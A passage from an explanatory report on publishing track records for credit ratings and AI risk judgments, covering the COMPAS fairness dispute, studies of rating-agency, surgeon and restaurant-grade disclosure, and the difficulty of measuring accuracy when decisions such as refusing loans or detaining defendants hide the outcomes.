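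Small firms are likely to pay the most for each judgment. If an annual audit costs $50,000, a bank that makes 10,000 loans a year would pay $5 per loan, while a credit union that makes 500 would pay $100. Guha and colleagues note that large federal agencies completed their AI inventories more easily than small ones, and that securities law has lighter requirements for smaller companies. Letting small deployers send in their data and leave the report to the provider would remove much of this burden. It would not help a new provider with three customers, which would have to pay for a full audit out of very little revenue.

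A reporting duty could also slow improvements. If every new version required extensive paperwork before release, developers would update their models less often and known faults would last longer. A track record avoids that delay because the figures come after release, but a provider that updates its model every month would still have to compile twelve short records a year.

Even Standard & Poor's accepted that performance statistics reveal no trade secrets, but the case-level file that goes to the regulator is more sensitive. Guha and colleagues cite research showing that companies use the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, to learn about their competitors. A competitor could request a lender's file and study which applicants it approves. US law exempts confidential business information from disclosure, but a reporting rule should state that the exemption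 covers these files, so that lenders do not have to argue this each time.

Opponents of a mandate often prefer lawsuits and contracts, which impose no cost on companies whose products cause no trouble. A hospital can ask for a guarantee that a sepsis tool will perform well on its own patients, and an injured patient can sue. Both remedies work best when an error is visible, and a borrower can rarely tell that a credit score is wrong. A court may struggle to decide whether the provider or the deployer should pay. A hospital also gains little from a contract that guarantees an AUC of 0.75 if it never calculates the AUC.

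Supporters of disclosure can argue that a mandate would strengthen other remedies, such as contracts and lawsuits. With a published record, a buyer could write a standard measure into its contract, and a plaintiff could show what the provider knew about its errors and when. Opponents have a better case in fields where buyers are large and well informed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for example, can test any credit score on their own loans, so they would gain little from a provider's public report.

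### Removing ratings from the rules

A third remedy, which Congress tried with credit ratings, is for regulators to stop relying on the judgments. As long as federal rules relied on ratings, a bank or brokerage firm had a reason to buy a highly rated bond even if it doubted the rating. Ending that reliance reduces the damage from errors and makes investors judge the risk themselves. In July 2008 the SEC proposed removing ratings from several of its rules, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act ordered federal agencies to replace them with other standards of creditworthiness.

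The SEC proposed replacements in 2011 and adopted most of them in 2013 and 2014, according to GAO. Bank regulators did the same in 2012 and 2013. The SEC changed another rule, on trading by underwriters, in 2023.

| Rule | What replaced the rating |
|---|---|
| Capital that brokerage firms hold against bonds | The firm decides whether a bond has only minimal credit risk, following written procedures |
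| Which securities a company may sell under a filing the SEC has already approved | Five criteria written by the SEC |
| Which bonds a national bank may buy | The bank decides whether the issuer has adequate capacity to pay |
| Capital that banks hold against bonds backed by pools of loans | A formula that uses data on the loans in the pool, including late payments |
| Whether underwriters may trade a bond while they are selling it to the public | The lead underwriter's model must put the chance of default within a year below 0.055% |

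In three of these five rules, a private firm now makes the judgment that a rating agency used to make, and it has no duty to publish how often it is right. The underwriting rule replaces a letter grade, whose default history anyone can look up, with a probability from a model whose record the public can't see. Two brokerage firms can reach different conclusions about the same bond and hold different amounts of capital against it.

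GAO confirmed that the SEC had written a suitable standard for each rule, but it did not assess whether firms then judged bonds better. The change also did not apply to private contracts, and many investment funds still limit their managers to bonds above a certain rating.

The AI equivalent would be to remove scores from laws and official procedures, for example by no longer telling judges to consult a pretrial risk score. This would help where officials have made a score compulsory, but most deployers choose their systems voluntarily. No rule made hundreds of hospitals adopt Epic's sepsis model, so there was no requirement to repeal.

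Congress combined this remedy with disclosure in Dodd-Frank, which also required better performance statistics from credit rating agencies. People who choose to use a judgment need to know its track record at least as much as people who were required to use it.

### COMPAS and equal error rates

Some critics object that even an accurate score can be unfair. The best-known dispute is over the COMPAS reoffending score. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Its reporters matched the scores to later arrests and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest within two years.

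| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| Of those not rearrested, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, pointed to the second row. A medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants, so a judge could read it the same way for both.

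Both calculations were right. An invented example shows how this can happen with a perfectly calibrated score. Suppose that 60% of people graded high and 20% of people graded low are later rearrested, whichever of two groups they belong to. The first group has 500 people in each grade, so its base rate is 40%. The second has 250 people graded high and 750 graded low, so its base rate is 30%. Among people who are never rearrested, 200 of 600 in the first group (33%) were graded high, compared with 100 of 700 in the second (14%). The same grade corresponds to the same risk in both groups, but the false positive rate is higher in the first.

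Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that this conflict is almost unavoidable. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, credit the result to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova and give a short proof. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who are not rearrested, and y the average score of those who are. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score must equal its base rate:

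$$x(1-p) + yp = p$$

Rearranging gives:

$$\frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Now suppose the scores are also balanced, meaning that x and y are each the same in both groups. The left side is then the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which is possible only if the groups have equal base rates. The one exception is a perfect score, which gives 0 to everyone who is not rearrested and 1 to everyone who is. Chouldechova reached a similar result for yes-or-no predictions like those in the table. If a high score means the same chance of rearrest in both groups but the base rates differ, the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups.

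Zehlike and colleagues adjust scores to a chosen compromise between calibration and balance, because they think decision-makers should not pick just one criterion. They tested the method on the COMPAS data. Someone still has to choose the compromise, and in a criminal court that should be a legislature or a judge.

A reporting rule can favor one side of the dispute through the measures it requires, but it cannot settle it. COMPAS would have looked fair if a regulator had required only calibration by group, while any calibrated score would look unfair under a rule that required only error rates, whenever base rates differ between groups. Supporters of track records should therefore ask for every row of the table, for each group. They can also point out that the dispute itself depended on a track record, which ProPublica's reporters had to assemble themselves.

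Rearrest is also a poor measure of crime. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two neighborhoods commit a new offense, and police catch 80% of offenders in one and 40% in the other. The rearrest rates will be 24% and 12%. A score perfectly calibrated to rearrest will rate the residents of the first neighborhood as twice as dangerous, and an audit against arrest records will find it accurate. Disclosing how the outcome is defined would not correct the police data.

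Court rulings on COMPAS have mostly concerned procedure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court held that a judge could consider a risk score at sentencing without violating the defendant's right to due process. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal court in New York ordered that the plaintiffs' expert receive information on how the scores are computed.

### Uses that accuracy cannot justify

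Some uses may be wrong however accurate the system is. A court that detains a defendant because of a risk score does so partly on the basis of what other people with similar records did. Better statistics would make the forecast more reliable, but the defendant would still not have done what it predicts. Face recognition at a political protest does more harm as it becomes more accurate, because it leaves fewer protesters anonymous.

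Lawmakers have accepted versions of this argument. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, however accurate the systems are. The Act still allows systems that assess the risk of reoffending on other grounds. In 2019 San Francisco barred its police and most other city departments from using face recognition.

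Supporters of track records can agree with these bans, since publishing a system's error rate does not make its use legitimate. A reporting rule should include this point, or a police force might present a good record as permission to use a system. Most risk judgments are not candidates for a ban. Few people object in principle to a hospital estimating which patients will develop sepsis, and accuracy is one of the main things the public needs to know about that kind of system.

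Disclosure laws are easier to pass than bans. Guha and colleagues observe that lawmakers can ban police face recognition only if they broadly agree that its harms outweigh its benefits, while a disclosure law requires them to agree only that the public should know about it. But because disclosure is easier, lawmakers could choose it for a practice they should have prohibited.

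## Do published track records change which judgments people rely on?

A reporting rule can improve risk judgments if someone reads the figures and compares suppliers, customers move to the better ones, and the suppliers that lose business improve. A supplier may also improve to protect its reputation, even if no customer leaves. Researchers have tested parts of this process for credit ratings, heart surgery and restaurant hygiene.

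### Seven rating agencies, 2000 to 2009

In *The Performance Disclosures of Credit Rating Agencies*, Bai (2010) asked whether borrowers gave more business to the agencies with better records. The SEC had required performance figures only since 2007, but data vendors such as Bloomberg had sold the underlying rating histories since the 1990s. Nearly every financial institution subscribed to Bloomberg, including those that advised borrowers on their debt, so Bai could study a decade in which borrowers had at least indirect access to the records.

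The study covers the seven registered, borrower-paid agencies that rated companies. Bai measured market share by counting new ratings in the agencies' 10% samples and calculated performance from Bloomberg data. The table gives the results for long-term ratings of industrial companies, where six of the seven agencies were active. A "fallen angel" is a borrower whose rating drops from investment grade to a lower grade or to default.

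| Agency | Share of new ratings | Yearly default ratio | Yearly fallen-angel ratio | Rating changes per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard & Poor's | 42.7% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.23 |
| Moody's | 31.1% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Fitch | 16.9% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Japan Credit Rating Agency | 3.5% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Rating and Investment Information (Japan) | 3.0% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| DBRS (Canada) | 2.8% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

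Standard & Poor's and Moody's had the highest default ratios and the least stable ratings, yet together they won about three quarters of the new business. The pattern was similar for ratings of banks and other financial institutions, where the two agencies had nearly identical records but Moody's market share was almost twice Standard & Poor's.

Bai then compared the agencies' market shares in the three years before the 2006 Reform Act with those in the three years after it, when the financial crisis had widely publicized the agencies' failures. The overall change was not statistically significant, though with only seven agencies to compare, the test could have missed a fairly large shift. The changes that did occur were the opposite of what supporters of disclosure would hope for. The combined share of Standard & Poor's and Moody's in new industrial ratings rose from 68.5% to 77.4%, while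 the share of DBRS fell from 4.4% to 0.3%.

Bai used regressions to separate the effect of performance from that of size. A regression estimates how strongly each factor is associated with a result when the other factors are held constant. Each of the 154 observations was one agency's share of one type of rating in one year. The explanatory factors were the agency's default, fallen-angel and rating-change ratios over the previous year and the previous three years, and its market share over the previous three years.

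Past market share had a coefficient of 0.85, so if two agencies had the same record but one's past share was 10 percentage points higher, its share this year would be expected to be about 8.5 points higher. None of the performance measures was significant at the 5% level. The closest was the frequency of large rating changes, and agencies with more of them had larger shares. Bai repeated the analysis without borrowers from each agency's home region, in case Canadian firms preferred a Canadian agency. In that version, a higher default ratio was followed by a significantly larger market share. When Bai limited this version to 2007 to 2009, only past market share mattered, though that test had 48 observations.

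These results are good evidence that borrowers did not reward low default ratios, but weaker evidence that they ignored accuracy, because a raw default ratio does not measure accuracy. Suppose one agency rates 100 shaky companies B and four fail, while another rates 100 solid companies A and none fails. Both may have rated every company correctly, but the first has the worse default ratio. Bai did not adjust for the riskiness of each agency's clients, and the two Japanese agencies' samples contained only Japanese companies. Bai's ratios also divide defaults by the number of ratings an agency assigned during the period, so the figure of 0.06 does not mean that 6% of Moody's clients failed each year.

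The fallen-angel ratio is a somewhat fairer test, since it counts only borrowers that the agency had rated as safe. On that measure Fitch was no better than its two larger rivals, and its advantage in the default column may come partly from its choice of clients. DBRS still did better than all three. A stricter study would compare different agencies' ratings of the same companies at the same time.

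### Why borrowers did not switch

In 2010 a borrower who wanted to compare rating agencies had to work through a lot of material. The 10% sample from Moody's alone had 463,061 rows. A.M. Best, an insurance specialist, filed many insurers under "corporate issuers", where other agencies put industrial companies. Moody's used a grade that meant a company was "typically" in default, so a reader had to search the news to find out whether it was. Bai argues from psychological research that people faced with this much material rely on a simple cue, such as a well-known name.

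Borrowers also had little reason to make the effort. No law required them to choose an agency on merit, and investors expected bonds to be rated by a familiar agency. A finance director who picked an unknown one would have had to defend the choice to those investors without an authoritative ranking of agencies to cite. Since borrowers paid for the ratings, they may have cared more about getting a high rating than an accurate one.

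Bai proposed four remedies:

1. A central website would hold every agency's data.
2. All agencies would use the same categories, symbols and formats.
3. A borrower registering a new bond would have to explain its choice of agency with reference to the agency's record.
4. A public board would rank the agencies by performance. Senator Al Franken had proposed a board that would assign rating jobs to agencies, but Congress left it out of Dodd-Frank and asked for a study. Bai preferred a board that published rankings and left the choice to borrowers.

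The EU's central database and the SEC's 2014 instructions have since put much of the first two into practice. The case for a ranking rests on experiments and market data from other fields. When a researcher posted in-store lists of brands sorted by unit price, customers saved an average of 2%. Investors moved money into mutual funds when the research company Morningstar raised their star ratings and out when it lowered them, beyond what the funds' underlying performance explained.

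Rankings are harder to justify for AI risk judgments. Lending systems A and B from the earlier example would tie if a regulator ranked them by AUC, though B would leave a bank short of reserves. A ranking by raw default ratio would put the lender or provider with the safest customers first. A requirement to explain a choice would be easier to apply. A hospital could be required to record the published figures for the sepsis tool it bought and at least one rival, and to give its reasons. Staff would have to read the figures, but they could still choose a lower-ranked tool that suited their patients better.

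### Rating quality after Dodd-Frank

Ratings could also have improved without any change in market share, if the agencies had responded to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. In the best-known study of this, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings from 2006 until the law passed in July 2010 with ratings from then until May 2012.

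| Measure | Change after the law passed |
|---|---|
| Odds that a bond had a rating below investment grade | 1.19 times as high |
| Odds of a "false warning" | 1.84 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | From 2.46% to 1.25% |

Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies had become more cautious without becoming more accurate. Investors reacted less to a downgrade because it was now less informative about the company. The effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small share, which the researchers interpret as a sign that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more reputation to protect there.

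The "false warning" figure counts every bond rated below investment grade that does not default within a year, but such a rating is not a forecast of default within a year. In GAO's hypothetical matrix, only 4 of 541 borrowers rated B defaulted, and almost all of the rest would have counted as false warnings. The weaker price reactions are better evidence, because they reflect how informative investors found downgrades.

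Disclosure probably did not cause these changes. The standardized performance figures arrived in 2014, two years after the data end, and the SEC's earlier disclosure rules were already in place when Dodd-Frank passed in July 2010. The law did immediately increase agencies' legal risk. Agencies had long defeated most lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. Dodd-Frank made it easier to sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a bond properly, and for the SEC to penalize agencies.

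Investors may sue a rating agency if a bond it rated investment grade defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating for a company that stays solvent. An agency can therefore protect itself by lowering all its ratings a little. Dodd-Frank also exposed agencies to liability as experts if their ratings appeared in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, the market for asset-backed bonds froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for those bonds.

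The maker of a sepsis tool would also be tempted to overstate risk if it could be sued for missed cases but not for false alarms. It could raise every patient's stated risk in the same proportion without changing the tool's AUC. A table of stated and observed rates would reveal the change because it shows both overestimates and underestimates. This is a reason to combine liability with a track record, though no study of Dodd-Frank has tested that combination directly, because the law's liability and disclosure provisions took effect four years apart.

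*The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) found that corporate ratings performed no worse during or after the crisis, and that most tests showed an improvement afterward. The improvement would be consistent with agencies responding to criticism and regulatory pressure, which could have happened even if nobody had read a transition matrix.

The law also affected borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, report that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that companies near the boundary of investment grade became less likely to seek a third rating, usually from Fitch, to support a new bond when a change in how regulations used multiple ratings altered the official value of a rating.

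### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York and Pennsylvania provide the clearest test of whether published records change professionals' behavior. In December 1990 New York began publishing death rates for each hospital that performed coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries to the heart. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both in November of that year. The states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look worse for taking difficult cases.

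The adjustment could use only what was in the database. A surgeon may know that a patient's diabetes is unusually severe, while the database records only that the patient has diabetes. Refusing that patient improves the surgeon's published record. Many surgeons also do too few operations for chance to even out, so one or two unlucky deaths can put them near the bottom of the list.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare the change in the two states with the change in the rest of the country. Medicare is the US public insurance program for older people. Their main group was almost 1.8 million heart attack patients. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but a heart attack is an emergency, so report cards should not alter who arrives at hospital with one. The researchers judged how ill patients had been from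 their hospital use in the previous year.

After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than the national trend would have predicted. Heart attack patients showed no such decline in illness. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a typical 13%, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase.

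Among patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, from 5.5%. One version of the analysis also found a rise of 0.8 points in deaths within a year, but the other found no significant change. Hospital spending increased for both sick and healthy patients, although the increase was not significant when the comparison included only three neighboring states.

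Among patients who had bypass surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, which a regulator looking only at the published record would have seen as a success. The fall is close to the improvement that earlier studies had credited to better care, but Dranove and colleagues attribute it to the healthier mix of patients. Their interpretation matches a survey they cite, in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients for surgery, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

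The report cards had some of the intended effects. Earlier research had found that highly rated surgeons and hospitals gained market share, and that one poorly rated hospital changed its methods. Dranove and colleagues found that teaching hospitals, which they took as a rough sign of quality, treated a growing share of the sickest heart attack patients. They still judged that the program had done more harm than good in the short run. They had data for at most four years after publication began, and they caution that the long-run benefits could be large, since better surgeons might enter and worse ones leave.

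The surgeons were the most important readers of the figures, and they responded immediately because their names were attached. AI providers might respond similarly, and they could also choose their cases. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for a forecast of 5%, and lower scores are better. The maker of a sepsis tool could therefore improve its average by advising hospitals not to use the tool on patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict. Comparing stated and observed rates in each risk band gives makers less reason to do this, because a tool that gives ten patients a 50% risk matches the observed rate if five of them fall ill.

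### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades have become the standard example of disclosure that works. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within two months, Los Angeles County had adopted a rule that inspectors would give each restaurant a letter grade to display in its window. Cities in the county could decide when to make the display compulsory, and most had done so by the end of 1998.

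*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) matched inspection records to sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterward, customers acted on the grades, and a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than one with a B. Restaurants reacted too, and inspection scores rose by about 5%.

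Higher scores do not prove that kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors may have become more lenient once a low grade could cost an owner money. So Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. The figure was widely cited, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. New York City set aside $3.2 million for its program.

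Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the 20% result and showed why it was unreliable. The original hospital data covered 1995 to 1999. Records going back to 1983 showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading started. The original method produced almost the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, none of which had changed their grading rules. They also found that the statistical model had left out a term its design required, and adding it removed the effect.

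Jin and Leslie replied in the same journal in 2019. They stood by their finding of a decline relative to the rest of California, but acknowledged that it was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California alone. They suggested that the effects of the Los Angeles rule might have spilled over into neighboring counties. That is possible, but a spillover and a receding outbreak would look much the same in these data.

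Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, so the evidence that customers responded to the grades still stands. Only the last link, from higher scores to fewer illnesses, is now in doubt, and a better study might not settle it. Ho and colleagues had wanted to use hospital admissions as the main outcome in a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and King County, but they found that admissions vary so much by chance that even a true fall of 20% would be hard to detect.

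A regulator introducing track records for AI could avoid some of this uncertainty by planning the evaluation in advance. It could collect default or sepsis data for several years before publication starts, then phase in the rule across lenders or hospitals in random order. Defaults are far more common than hospital admissions for food poisoning, so an improvement in lending should be easier to detect.

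Restaurant grades had an advantage over rating agencies' transition matrices because a letter is easy to understand and diners see it at the door, when they can still go elsewhere. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, tested how much presentation matters. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A warning message shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to earn a second. But simple public grades do not always have large effects. Ho and colleagues cite research in which nursing home report cards moved patients toward better homes only minimally.

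### Who would read an AI track record

A diner can avoid a restaurant with a bad grade, but a loan applicant or a patient usually can't choose the scoring system. The banks, hospitals and police forces that buy the systems could switch, but there is little evidence on whether they use published accuracy figures. Model cards are little used during care, but that tells us little about how hospitals choose software. Face recognition companies publicize their NIST results, which suggests only that they expect buyers to care. Neither fact shows that a buyer chose a different system because of a published number.

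Buyers probably read a track record more carefully when mistakes would hurt them. A bank loses money when its system understates the risk of default, so it has a strong reason to look for that error. When the system overstates the risk, the bank loses some profitable customers without knowing it, and the applicants don't get their loans. Hospitals bear part of the harm from a missed case of sepsis, through longer stays and lawsuits. A police force loses very little when its software wrongly marks someone as dangerous.

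Publication alone is therefore most likely to work for predictions of loan defaults and least likely to work in security. When errors harm outsiders, some other reader needs both the figures and the power to act on them. Medicare already has that role in its pilot program on treatment approvals. A court could do the same by refusing to consider a risk score without seeing its record, and a city council could make renewal of a police contract depend on the latest figures.

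## Can accuracy be measured when the judgment changes the outcome?

A court or city council that asks for a system's track record may get one with large gaps, because acting on a risk judgment can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. If a lender refuses a loan, for example, no one can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. Credit rating agencies rarely have this problem. A poor rating can raise a borrower's interest costs, but once investors hold the bond, the borrower either repays or defaults, whatever the rating. Agencies lose track of some borrowers after withdrawing their ratings, but the outcomes still occur and someone could look them up.

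### Refused, treated and detained

Statisticians use the term selective labels for outcomes that can be observed only in some cases because of an earlier decision. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes once advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a machine-learning system could make better decisions than its loan officers. When the system would have refused someone an officer had accepted, D'Amour could check whether that person repaid. This was impossible when the system would have accepted someone an officer had refused, because that person never received a loan.

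A lender that improves its system using only its own loans will tend to correct the mistakes that cost it money and miss those that harm applicants.

Diagnosis has the same gap, because doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they send for a definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models for detecting acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). A doctor who orders further tests for a patient with a normal ECG usually has another reason to worry, such as severe chest pain. Many of these patients turn out to be ill, so a model trained on tested patients can learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign.

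Treatment causes a different problem because it changes the outcome. Suppose a sepsis tool gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk, and 30 of them would in fact develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors give early antibiotics, which prevent half the cases. Only 15 patients develop sepsis, so the tool appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. Its measured accuracy would have been higher if the doctors had ignored it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) observes that many prediction methods wrongly assume that decisions have no effect on outcomes.

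A decision can also make a wrong forecast look right. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they do not expect to recover. The patient dies, and nobody can know whether the forecast was correct. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' opinions of what would have happened to such patients if treatment had continued. These opinions are informed guesses, and the experts may share the pessimism that led the doctors to withdraw treatment.

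A defendant held in jail before trial cannot choose to miss a court date or commit a new offense in the community. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that bail decisions therefore hide the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict. If judges detain most people with the highest score, the rearrest rate for that score comes only from the few they released. The judges probably released those few because something else about them was reassuring, so the top score from a tool like COMPAS could look too harsh even if it was accurate.

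### One thousand loan applications

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The bank accepts 600, and 30 of them default, a rate of 5%. To know the default rate among all applicants, the bank would need to know how many of the other 400 would have defaulted. If none would have, the rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. If all would have, it is 430 out of 1,000, or 43%. The bank's records are consistent with any rate in between.

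More data of the same kind would not narrow the range. A bank with a million applicants and the same proportions would also get 3% to 43%. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) distinguishes this ambiguity from ordinary statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the number of cases grows.

The two extremes are implausible because a bank is neither always wrong nor always right about the people it refuses. Mansouri narrows the range by limiting how much the odds of a bad outcome can differ between cases whose outcomes are observed and cases whose outcomes are not, when their recorded information is similar. The odds of default among the accepted borrowers are 30 to 570. The table applies a simplified version of this method, treating the 400 refused applicants as a single group.

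| Assumption about the 400 refused applicants | Would have defaulted | Default rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None would have defaulted | 0 | 3.0% |
| Same odds as accepted borrowers | 20 | 5.0% |
| Twice the odds | 38 | 6.8% |
| Four times the odds | 70 | 10.0% |
| All would have defaulted | 400 | 43.0% |

If a regulator assumes that refused applicants are at least as risky as accepted ones, but have at most four times the odds of default, the range narrows to 5–10%. The bank cannot confirm that limit from its records, so the published figure depends on an assumption from outside the data.

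Hidden outcomes can make it impossible to tell which of two systems is better. Mansouri gives an example in which outcomes are visible for only a quarter of the population, and half of those are bad. A system that predicts a bad outcome for everyone and one that predicts a good outcome for everyone are each right in half of the visible cases, but either could be far more accurate than the other across the whole population.

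The ambiguity is smaller when a new system mostly agrees with past decisions. Suppose a system would accept 550 of the bank's 600 borrowers and 100 of the applicants the bank refused. If 20 of those 550 borrowers defaulted, the default rate among the 650 people the system would accept is between 3.1% and 18.5%. The other 300 refused applicants don't affect this range, because the system would refuse them too. A regulator could therefore ask a bank how many people a new system would accept that the old one refused, since only their unknown outcomes widen the range.

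A table comparing stated and observed default rates for the loans a bank actually made doesn't have this gap, so the finding about borrowers under 30 in LoanCheck's invented report still holds.

### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is for the bank to lend to a few of the applicants it would normally refuse, chosen at random. Suppose it lends to 40 of the 400, and 8 default. Its best estimate is then that 20% of all refused applicants would have defaulted, which puts the default rate among all 1,000 at 11%. An estimate from only 40 loans is rough, but the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 7% to 17%, far narrower than the 3% to 43% range possible without those loans.

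If each default costs the bank $5,000 and each repaid loan earns $1,000, the 40 loans lose $8,000 in total. The 8 borrowers who default also damage their credit. The bank can limit both harms by lending to fewer of its riskiest applicants and giving each of them more weight in the accuracy calculation.

A hospital could similarly run a blood test on a random sample of patients whom its sepsis tool did not flag. But it could not ethically leave a random sample of flagged patients untreated if it believed the treatment worked. A court running the equivalent of the bank's experiment would have to release some defendants whom a judge considered dangerous, putting strangers at risk.

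Where nobody will accept random decisions, researchers can use the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, did this with bail decisions in New York City. Their approach works when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. An invented example has two judges with 1,000 defendants each:

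1. The lenient judge releases 900 people, and police rearrest 135 of them. The strict judge releases 700, and police rearrest 84.
2. Researchers apply the risk tool to the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes they know, and pick out the 200 with the highest scores. Of these, 65 were rearrested.
3. If a court had detained those 200 as well, it would have released 700 people, with 70 rearrests.
4. The tool and the strict judge would have released equal numbers, but the tool's choices would have led to 14 fewer rearrests.

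Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could have reduced failures such as missed court dates by up to 25% without more detention, or reduced detention by up to 42% without more failures.

The comparison cannot cover people whom even the most lenient judge would detain. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes this point about any case that every expert decides the same way. In lending, there are also few lenient decisions to learn from if most staff follow a single system, as loan officers did with LoanCheck in almost 98% of cases. Comparing different banks does not solve this, because applicants choose where to apply.

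A randomized trial can measure whether an AI system helps the people who use it, even if many outcomes stay hidden. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which some decision-makers see the system's advice and others do not. Suppose two groups of loan officers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned applications:

| | Accepted | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without the AI | 600 | 30 | 570 |
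| Officers with the AI | 620 | 24 | 596 |

Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of applicants who would default, so that unknown number cancels out when the groups are compared. The officers with the AI accepted 6 fewer future defaulters, so they must have refused 6 more. They also accepted 26 more people who repaid, so they wrongly refused 26 fewer. The trial gives only a range for how the AI would perform without the officers, because the AI might accept people whom neither group accepted. The method assumes that a borrower is equally likely to repay whoever approved the loan.

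Before using a new system, hospitals can test it silently by scoring every patient without showing staff the scores, so the system cannot influence treatment. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way in 2024. Doctors still treat patients they believe are ill, so a silent test removes only the effects of the alert. It also postpones any benefit. Four other US health systems could not test both versions of Epic's model silently because they depended on the alerts for patient care. In a silent test of a lending model, refused applicants would still not receive loans, so lenders could not observe whether they would have repaid.

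An organization can sometimes find missing outcomes in someone else's records. A hospital could learn from other hospitals' records what happened to patients who went elsewhere. A bank could check whether an applicant it refused repaid another lender, although refused applicants who are accepted elsewhere are probably safer than those who are not. Mansouri tested how to choose which cases to trace, using loans whose outcomes were known but hidden from the analysis. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed 61% of the ambiguity in the measure studied when the method picked the most informative cases, but only 16% when cases were picked at random.

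A lender can report a range for the outcomes that remain missing. This costs almost nothing, but a range of 3% to 43% is of little use to a buyer, and a lender that chooses its own assumptions can make the range as narrow as it likes. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every lender to publish the widest possible range and the ranges under the same two or three assumptions, such as twice and four times the odds.

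### Rare events and slow outcomes

Even when every outcome is visible, a system may have handled too few cases for its provider to show that it is safe. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A provider therefore needs about 300 cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A single failure raises the number to about 470. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the provider needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

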